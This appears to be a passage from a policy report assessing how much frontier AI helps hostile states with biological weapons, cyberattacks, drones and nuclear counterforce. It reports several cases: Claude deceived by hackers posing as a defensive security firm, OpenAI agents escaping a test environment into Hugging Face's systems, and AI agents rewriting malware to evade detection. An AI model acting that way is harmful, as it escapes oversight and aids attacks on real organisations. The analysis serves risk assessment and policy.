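But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the group without AI to succeed and 40.4 percent of the group with it, so they recruited too few people for a task this hard. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Doubling the odds from the 6.6 percent baseline would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of five.

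Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. With AI, 68.8 percent of participants learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

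The team also combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The estimate is useful as a rough upper limit on how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in these conditions, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the team chose the method after seeing the results.

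The models' errors and the participants' behaviour help explain the modest effect. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a skilled person does the work. People who used AI more did not do better, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model an image.

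More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which is the result that most challenges the tacit-knowledge objection. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But participants did much worse than expected at making a virus and assembling DNA. Tacit knowledge is apparently a serious barrier to some tasks and a small one to others, and experts aren't very good at predicting which.

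### Why the trial says little about governments

A state weapons programme employs trained scientists, but the trial did not test AI on such people. Its results could therefore overstate or understate how much AI would help a hostile state.

AI might help a state less. It helped novices most with keeping cells alive, which a professional microbiologist already knows how to do. The trial didn't test acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the separate steps into one project, and a government can manage much of that without AI. It also didn't test large-scale production and delivery, which defeated or delayed earlier state programmes and which nobody could ethically test in full.

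Equally, AI might help experts more than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, which would explain other researchers' reports that AI speeds up the work of trained scientists. If nine out of ten suggestions are wrong, a novice may waste eight weeks on them, while a specialist may discard them in an afternoon.

OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the most capable systems of 2026 are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

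### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Under the definition Anthropic gave in September 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

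In June 2026 Anthropic treated its most capable model, Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These two conclusions are compatible, because a model can save an experienced team months of reading, planning and failed experiments without being able to replace its best scientist. The model would be a real help to a government that already has such a team, but it could not yet substitute for the team in a country that lacks one.

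Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is close to what Aschenbrenner imagined for North Korea, where he thought a shortage of top scientists was holding back the weapons programme. If Anthropic is right, his scenario had not arrived by June 2026, but it was near enough that Anthropic had trouble ruling it out.

The condition "without its safeguards" matters because the public version of Anthropic's model, Fable 5, sends many biology and chemistry requests to an older model instead, according to HLTH (2026). Anthropic had decided that its existing safeguards were no longer sufficient, partly because it worried about well-resourced malicious users. Such precautions would not restrain a government that had stolen the model's weights and ran them on its own machines, but they could obstruct one that rented access under a false name.

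On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also had CB-1 capabilities and fell short of CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty". It kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

The CB-1 judgment is partly a precaution. According to the newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as dangerous because the company can't show that it is safe, which is sensible for a company that sells access to it. But the label isn't proof that an amateur has succeeded or would succeed.

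The evidence behind the CB-2 judgment is more relevant to states. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the system card, teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists in a tabletop study, where participants plan on paper instead of working in a laboratory. If this is accurate, it suggests that AI can replace some specialist knowledge at the planning stage. It doesn't show that the generalists could have carried out their plans, and many plans in past state programmes failed at that stage.

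*CB Threat Models*, another unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic's April 2026 assessment found an earlier model, Mythos Preview, poor at judging how complicated an experiment should be, even on paper. A specialist could correct that fault, so it would hinder an inexperienced team more than an established weapons laboratory.

This evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's assessments of its own models. The company has a commercial reason to find them safe enough to sell, and critics suspect it also has a reason to make them sound powerful. Outsiders have begun to examine its methods. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic's tests are meant to determine whether a model can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. Acceleration is a lower bar than replacement, and it is the relevant one for a state that already employs experts.

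### An experiment that would measure help to a state

A better experiment would use experienced professionals with general training in microbiology and engineering but no background in weapons, roughly the people a minor state programme could recruit. Researchers would randomly assign teams rather than individuals to work with or without AI. Every team would have the same budget and equipment and would try to produce a harmless substitute.

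Some teams without AI should also get a few weeks of help from an experienced specialist. A government can sometimes hire such a person, so the study should test whether AI is more useful than that help. Other teams should work under restrictions like those of a secret programme, with limited contact between colleagues. Comparing them with teams that could talk freely would show whether AI makes up for the isolation.

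The researchers would measure how long each team took, how often it failed, and whether it could repeat its results on a somewhat larger scale. Counting only complete successes would lose information, as Hong and colleagues found.

Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose 30 percent of teams succeed without AI and 60 percent succeed with it. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect), the number of teams needed in each group is about

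7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39.

Comparing just these two groups would require about 390 scientists, working in teams of five, perhaps for months. Only a government or a group of AI developers could pay for that, and they might have good reasons to keep the results secret. A smaller experiment could still detect a large difference in speed.

Even the full version would leave out the final steps of building and delivering a weapon. It could show that AI had removed one obstacle, but investigators would have to use intelligence and history to judge how many remained.

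### Known weapons and unprecedented ones

Most of the evidence so far concerns AI help with known weapons. Such help could matter a great deal to a terrorist group. It would add little to Russia's programme, and it might help North Korea make a more reliable version of a weapon it can already produce. In April 2026 Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from such help as "very low but not negligible", according to *CB Threat Models*.

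Neither a chemical stockpile nor a known biological agent is likely to destroy a large country, and North Korea's nuclear weapons can already do terrible damage to one. To gain a new ability to threaten annihilation, the regime would need to have a disease much worse than any in recent history and be confident that the disease would behave as its scientists predicted.

According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic defined CB-2 in April by potential harm, as significant help toward weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In September it described the same threshold as replacing rare experts. A model might meet only the second description. It could do the work of a leading scientist and still be unable to design a disease that damaging, because some biological questions can be settled only by experiments that take time and carry a high risk of detection.

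A pandemic could be "far beyond" COVID-19 and still fall far short of annihilating humanity. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of the world's population. A disease that killed ten times as many people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but more than 90 percent of humanity would survive it.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers considered the most extreme case, human extinction, through nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They could not show that AI would definitely create an extinction threat in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out. They also thought that extinction would require an actor trying to cause it, which is not the aim of a ruler who wants concessions.

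A contagious weapon would endanger the regime that released it. Cordesman reported that some analysts thought North Korea's lack of modern medical facilities would leave it highly vulnerable to a biological attack in return. It would be just as vulnerable if its own disease spread back across the border. To use such a weapon and survive, the regime would need a secret vaccine, enough doses for at least its army and elite, and confidence that the vaccine would keep working as the disease evolved. AI might eventually help with the vaccine too, but needing one makes the project much larger and harder to hide than designing a pathogen alone.

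## What AI adds to hostile states' cyberattacks

The evidence on AI and hacking is much better than the evidence on AI and biological weapons, because researchers can let a model attack a practice network without endangering anyone, and AI companies have caught government hackers using their products. AI clearly makes break-ins faster and cheaper. But killing thousands of people through a computer network takes several more steps, and there is little sign so far that AI helps much with the last of them.

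### What frontier models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts.

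Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent could plausibly succeed three times in ten, so luck may explain part of the improvement. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

In a long attack, a model that is slightly more reliable at each step can succeed twice as often. If a model had the same independent chance of completing each step, it would need a 96.3 percent chance per step to finish all 32 steps in three attempts out of ten, and 98.4 percent to finish in six. This calculation is a simplification, because in real attempts a model can retry a step that fails.

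AISI also times human experts on shorter exercises, or estimates their times, to find the longest tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI can no longer measure the best models well with these exercises. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process.

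In September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's risk scale. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

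In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer itself. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws in well-protected software, but OpenAI reported no test against a live organisation defending itself. The company was judging its own product, though it had little to gain commercially from the rating. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first planned to limit the model's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

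### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks are small and have no active defenders. The model starts inside the network and isn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Even mediocre defenders could make a large difference. Suppose they had a 5 percent chance of catching and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. The intruder would then have about a 19 percent chance (0.95³²) of going undetected throughout. A model that succeeds in 60 percent of attempts on an undefended network would succeed in only about 12 percent on this one.

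At that rate, AI would still be good enough for theft but may be too unreliable for coercion. A thief could try a hundred companies and rob the twelve that failed to notice. A government that wants to black out one particular city has far fewer targets, and each failed attempt warns the people who run them.

Real organisations can also have weak defences. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) escaped a test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. No government directed the attack, but it is evidence that AI agents can break into a real company as well as a simulated one.

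AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its industrial skills. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, so it would be wrong to assume that AI can't handle industrial systems. But a power company also has engineers who can notice a strange reading and operate the equipment by hand, and devices that automatically protect the machinery.

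### How hostile governments have used AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to spy on companies and governments. It made the case public two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had persuaded Claude that they were a security company running a defensive test, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself in attacks on about 30 targets, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

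Other governments seemed to be well behind. As of February 2026, Google had not seen any state group use its Gemini models to automate large parts of an attack, according to CyberScoop. One North Korean group was asking Gemini for technical support several days a week.

By May, a North Korean group called APT45 was sending Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that this gave the group a collection of attacks that would have been impractical to manage without AI. The report also describes Russia-linked malware that was used against Ukrainian organisations and contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage.

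The most detailed public case of a hostile state automating cyberattacks is Russian. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group whose activities match earlier reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. The hackers stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

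Defenders could previously slow such a group by learning to recognise its tools, because building new ones took skilled people. Anthropic thinks AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, at least in theory.

In November, Google reported that a North Korean group had attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe, partly by tampering with AI coding tools (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes an earlier case in which North Koreans used Claude in a fraudulent employment scheme.

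Iran's use of AI is also growing. Google's September findings centre on a group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Ynetnews' *Google*. Separately, people linked to the governments of Iran, China and Mali used Claude to make surveillance easier, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

### Theft and spying rather than mass harm

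In all these cases the hackers wanted money, secrets or better surveillance. The argument for a chip embargo assumes attempts or threats to kill civilians, and none of these cases involved either.

Some of the stolen material could still contribute to killing. The Russian group copied software for a drone's vision system from a manufacturer and spent several days working out how the system was built. According to Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), North Korea appears to be establishing itself as a permanent nuclear power "funded by cyber theft". The money AI helps North Korea steal may be the technology's largest contribution so far to the country's weapons of mass destruction.

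The hackers in the Claude and Gemini cases used models that American companies ran on their own chips. An embargo on chips would not have stopped them, though stricter checks on customers might have.

These reports give an incomplete picture of what governments want. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that a developer can see misuse only of its own models, and that capable hackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, which could mean that its safeguards worked or that it missed something. A government planning sabotage has more reason than a thief to keep its work off American servers.

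Preparations for sabotage can also remain hidden until a war. In 2024 US agencies warned that Chinese hackers had placed themselves inside the networks of American energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Counting thefts would not have revealed that aim. Although the record of 2025 and 2026 is good evidence of what North Korea and Iran do with AI in ordinary times, it is weak evidence of what either would do if its government were about to fall.

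### From a break-in to deaths

Three famous attacks, all older than today's AI models, suggest how difficult it is to kill large numbers of people this way.

WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, spread by itself in May 2017 to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. The attack disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments, and some emergency departments turned ambulances away. Researchers who later examined hospital records found no significant rise in deaths. North Korea had thus already disrupted a rich country's hospitals without using AI, but the attack fell far short of causing mass casualties.

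A month later Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which looked like a demand for ransom but was built to destroy data. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software and spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft, so its makers couldn't control where it went. The attack caused no known mass casualties either.

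The attacks on Ukraine's power grid came closer to physical harm. In December 2015 hackers who had been inside the networks of three electricity companies for months cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the power within about six hours, largely by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A year later a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Security researchers concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective devices so that equipment would be damaged. Since 2022 Russia has relied mainly on missiles and drones to destroy Ukrainian power stations, although it has kept hacking the grid.

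Storms give a rough idea of how long a blackout has to last before it kills thousands. In February 2021, a winter storm left more than four million Texas homes and businesses without electricity, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. Hurricane Maria cut off power to much of Puerto Rico for months in 2017, and the official estimate is 2,975 deaths. Both figures include people killed by the storms themselves. An attacker who wanted to kill thousands would therefore probably have to keep the power off for weeks over a large area, or for days in extreme cold across an area much bigger than Texas.

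Attacks on hospitals can kill more directly. In 2024 criminals disabled a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. Killing thousands this way would require disabling many hospitals for a long time.

**Getting in and moving around.** AI shortens this stage of an attack most. AISI's tests and the Russian case both support this, although human hackers were already good at it. However, of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware and only 6.5 percent had used it to move between machines, according to Mishcon de Reya.

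**Learning how the target works.** The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 needed months to study it. AI could probably cut this to weeks by reading stolen manuals and diagrams, much as the Russian group used it to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Cooling Tower is modest evidence that a model can also use what it learns about an industrial system.

Damaging a generator or a large transformer is harder than switching it off, but it does more lasting harm because a replacement can take a year or more to arrive. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested the worm on real centrifuges before using it on Iran's. AI might design such an attack, but the attacker would still want similar equipment to test it on.

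To keep the power off, an attacker has to hit many places at once and continue while repair crews work. AI could help a great deal with this, because a government can run many copies of a model. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one approach with small changes for each target. Power companies differ from one another more than those targets did, which has helped protect them. But Anthropic believes AI now makes unfamiliar systems easy to understand. If that proves true of industrial equipment, a hostile state could attack a hundred power companies with the staff it once needed for three.

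Whether people then die depends on the weather, how much fuel hospitals have for their generators, and how quickly the government can bring help, none of which AI lets the attacker control.

Cyberattacks offer weaker support for restricting computing power than engineered diseases would. A disease can keep spreading after release without further effort by the attacker, whereas a blackout ends when engineers restore power. Threatening a blackout is also awkward because the warning gives the victim a reason to search its networks. A national blackout lasting weeks would still be a catastrophe, and AI makes it more plausible than it was in 2015. But nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack on that scale, with or without AI.

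### Whether defenders gain as much

The same abilities help the people who protect computers. A software maker can use a model to find a flaw, then fix it for every customer at once. Google uses AI to discover flaws and repair them automatically. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested whether frontier models could find mistakes in how its staff had set up its own computers. OpenAI planned to expand access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity skills for defensive work first.

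Defenders have the advantage of being able to access and change their own code, but publishing a repair reveals the flaw it fixes. In November 2026 Google reported the first case it had seen of hackers using AI to find and exploit flaws with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The hackers' system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a repair, worked out what the flaw had been, and attacked websites that had not yet installed the repair. Some of the system's files contained comments in Russian, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, but Google did not tie it to a government.

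The danger to a victim depends on how long attackers have a working attack before the victim installs the repair. If a company installs repairs after 20 days and attackers need 30 days to exploit a new flaw, the company is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days.

A water company that takes two years, or 730 days, to install the same repair was already exposed for 700 days, and AI raises this to 729. Greater speed makes little difference to the slowest victims because attackers already had plenty of time to break in. If few governments have attacked them, lack of time was not the reason. AI could still put them at greater risk by enabling less skilled attackers to break in.

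Recent figures are worrying but hard to interpret. Attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security. But one month is a short period, and the count also rises when defenders search harder. Google's analysts say the new automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch, though the analysts expect this to change. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers are mostly exploiting known flaws faster and on a larger scale rather than inventing new ways to break in.

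AI also wastes defenders' time. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work appeared online, and security specialists had to check each one.

The balance between attack and defense probably differs between systems. Phones and browsers install security updates automatically, so AI that finds flaws early could make them safer. Power stations and waterworks often can't install updates without shutting down, and some use equipment that its maker no longer supports. These are also the systems an attacker would need to disable to cause mass casualties.

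North Korea has another advantage, because few of its people or industries depend on computer networks. It can attack American companies without much fear of similar damage to its own, so it gains more than it loses if AI makes cyberattacks cheaper for everyone. This weakens only the threat of a retaliatory cyberattack, since the United States can still retaliate by other means.

According to AISI, open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber skill, so defenders who get the newest models first have some time to use them. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a power company would struggle to replace its control equipment.

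## Claims about drone swarms, lost nuclear deterrents and weapons not yet invented

AI might worsen familiar dangers such as disease and cyberattacks, but Aschenbrenner's boldest predictions are about weapons that nobody has. In Situational Awareness he imagines mosquito-sized drones carrying deadly poison, sensors that find the quietest submarines, impenetrable missile defences, and new weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as powerful as existing ones.

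He concludes that the country that leads in superintelligence could dominate all the others, including nuclear powers, and that a poor dictatorship with a stolen model could threaten mass death. These conclusions partly conflict, because if the leader in AI could disarm any nuclear state, North Korea could lose the weapons it already has.

### The Gulf War comparison

In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

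He expects superintelligence to bring roughly ten years of military progress per calendar year. At that pace, a country two or three years ahead would have the same advantage the coalition had. He thinks a one-year lead could be enough, which would require progress about twice as fast.

AI has already sped up some kinds of research by more than this. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, estimates that at the earlier rate of progress, scientists would not have matched the AI system AlphaFold at predicting protein structures until the 2070s. It also cites an AI project that identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. But these are results on a computer, and someone still has to make each material and test whether it works as tank armour.

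Generous and colleagues explain why cheap checking matters. Suppose six mathematicians cost about $1 million per promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents might generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or roughly 30 cents each. An AI idea could then be three million times less likely to work and still be worth trying. This holds only where a computer can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one, as it can with code-breaking but not with a new torpedo, which needs expensive trials at sea.

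The comparison also overstates technology's role in the coalition's victory. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the losses were so lopsided because advanced weapons were used against badly trained troops, who had dug poor defensive positions and often failed to post sentries. US Marines in much older tanks also suffered very few losses. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly expects advanced AI to help most against unprepared armies and much less against modern ones.

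A country also has to turn an invention into something its forces can use. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) of RAND said that adopting a new technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for a drone swarm. An army that wanted the swarm would still need factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

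### Robots as the answer to the factory problem

Aschenbrenner answers the manufacturing objection in another Situational Awareness essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He thinks software is mainly what holds robots back, and that millions of AI researchers would soon improve it. Factories would at first have AI managers and human workers, and later only robots, which would build more factories. He concedes that physical tests are slower than simulations and that someone has to make the first robots, but expects this to cause "a few years of delay" at most.

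A delay of a few years is long compared with the leads under discussion, which are one to three years. The delay need not destroy the lead, since a rival would face the same problem, but it would give the rival time to steal the software or prepare its defences. A rival with more factories might also get through the delay faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if AI automated the whole industrial economy, countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China, could play a larger part.

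American weapons programmes are currently slow. The navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues worry that an enemy using AI could find a way to defeat such weapons faster than the United States can modify them. This slowness is a weakness, but the enemy would also need time to build its new weapon.

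Software is the main exception, because it needs no factory. Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon", one that gives its first owner a decisive advantage, is an AI system so good at finding flaws that it could disable an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. He calls this a "splendid first cyber strike" and says only that AGI might make it possible. Weisiger doubts it would leave an enemy defenceless, because even a superhuman hacker has no reliable way into computers that are physically cut off from outside networks. It would also be a strange weapon for North Korea to rely on, since an enemy that could no longer strike back in cyberspace could still retaliate with missiles.

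### Swarms of small drones

A drone swarm is a group of drones that communicate with one another to coordinate their movements. American soldiers tested a swarm of 40 in 2019. Rand (2023) warns in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* that as the necessary computing power spreads, swarms could make it easier to deliver chemical, biological or even nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner suggests that mosquito-sized drones could kill every member of an enemy nation. Nobody knows how to build such a drone. The Black Hornet 3, a tiny reconnaissance drone that several armies use, weighs about 33 grams, around ten thousand times as much as a mosquito, and flies for about 25 minutes. A mosquito-sized drone would have to carry a power source, sensors and poison, cope with wind, and find a particular person, perhaps after a journey of many kilometres. Insects show that tiny flying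 machines are physically possible, but insects can feed along the way.

A poor country would also struggle to make enough drones. If one drone in ten reached its victim, killing 50 million people would take 500 million drones. The automated factories Aschenbrenner describes might make that many, but North Korea would first have to acquire such factories.

Larger drones are a more realistic concern. Iran already makes attack drones in large numbers, and Russia has used them against Ukrainian cities. AI could help such drones keep flying when an enemy jams their radio signals, and choose targets without a human pilot. These abilities need a small chip in each drone rather than a data centre. But Weisiger points out that in Ukraine each improvement in drones has led to new defences, from targeted jamming to simple netting, so an army has to keep replacing the drones it loses. A surprise attack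 on civilians would meet fewer of these defences, and a few thousand drones might be enough for a massacre.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

A nuclear power deters attack with second-strike forces, which are weapons kept where an enemy can't destroy them all, typically in submarines or on mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome these forces. In his scenario, better sensors would locate the submarines and launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop any missiles that were still launched.

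Fearon thinks this is very unlikely against a country that has hidden its weapons well. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons at once, with no chance to rehearse, using thousands of machines that had never done the job together. Suppose the defender has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is then about a 64 percent chance that at least one survives. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one survives.

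The defender can also adapt, and may not need advanced AI to do so. Fearon suggests more decoys, bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities in advance, or submarines in large lakes where enemy ships can't follow. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon also draws on a book by Edward Geist, who argues that enough deception by the defender might make it impossible for any computer to combine the data from so many sensors.

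The best reply is that the attack need not be perfect if missile defences can stop the survivors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could break the present balance. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, the first strike destroys each with 95 percent probability, and defences stop 90 percent of the survivors. The probability that at least one warhead lands is:

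1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.10)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

If the attacker raised both figures to 99 percent, the probability would fall to about 1 percent, and a reckless government might accept that risk. So the important questions are whether AI could make both systems that good, and whether the attacker could know it had succeeded. The calculation also treats each warhead's chance of getting through as independent, but a single flaw in the defences could let many through.

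Aschenbrenner's evidence on missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional weapons, but about half of them were slow drones, and if 1 percent of 300 nuclear warheads got through, they could destroy three cities. He expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That would help against large numbers of missiles, but it would not by itself stop missiles that change course unpredictably, or a bomb on a ship.

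Pimpale's scenario also needs a lot of industry. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he says that first strikes become feasible if AI makes large space systems dramatically cheaper and speeds up military research. The attacker would need constellations of surveillance satellites, missile defences in space and more accurate weapons. Engineers understand these technologies, but deploying them on the necessary scale is too expensive or slow today.

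Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, agree that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, one state could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce others. But the podcast that interviewed them titled the episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (80,000 Hours, 2026). The "probably" seems right to me given the public evidence.

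### North Korea as the target

None of this would help a small nuclear state. North Korea could not build a space-based missile shield, and the United States, its main enemy, is the country most likely to build one. Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7 percent of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. But its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's or China's, and probably easier to find. Analysts have already located some of its missile bases using little more than commercial satellite photographs.

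*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, predicts that nuclear states without a comparable AI industry will eventually lose their deterrents, because countermeasures only delay the loss. If that is right, North Korea would become less able to extort other countries as American AI improved.

The period before that happened could be very dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has reason to launch them at the first ambiguous warning. North Korea has already arranged for retaliation if Kim is killed. It also can't inspect its enemies' software, so it may react to what it imagines American AI can do, a point Rand makes about military computing in general. AI could therefore make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely even if the regime had no advanced chips, and a chip embargo would not reduce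 that risk.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

Aschenbrenner's best precedent for a wholly new weapon is the hydrogen bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did about as much damage as a raid by hundreds of ordinary bombers. He writes in Situational Awareness that the hydrogen bomb multiplied that power a thousandfold seven years later. Few people in 1940 would have predicted either weapon, so it would be foolish to assume that no comparable weapons remain to be invented.

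Generous and colleagues know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this gives them little comfort because a country that made one would keep it secret. They say no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer might discover, so they want the United States to run such searches itself.

Fearon objects that if people may attribute to AI anything the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats with no possible defence. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere. To make a useful argument, a person has to say something about how the weapon would work and what its owner would need. It is fair to ask this of anyone proposing a particular policy, though an unforeseen weapon could still appear.

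### What a poor state could build from a design

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that designing a weapon often costs less than producing it. More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went on plants to produce the nuclear material. North Korea began running its reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and did not test a bomb until 2006, but it built the bomb, and later long-range missiles, despite poverty and sanctions. A poor state can make a few complicated weapons if its rulers care enough and have decades to do it. It can't make everything at once, or in the quantities that dominance requires.

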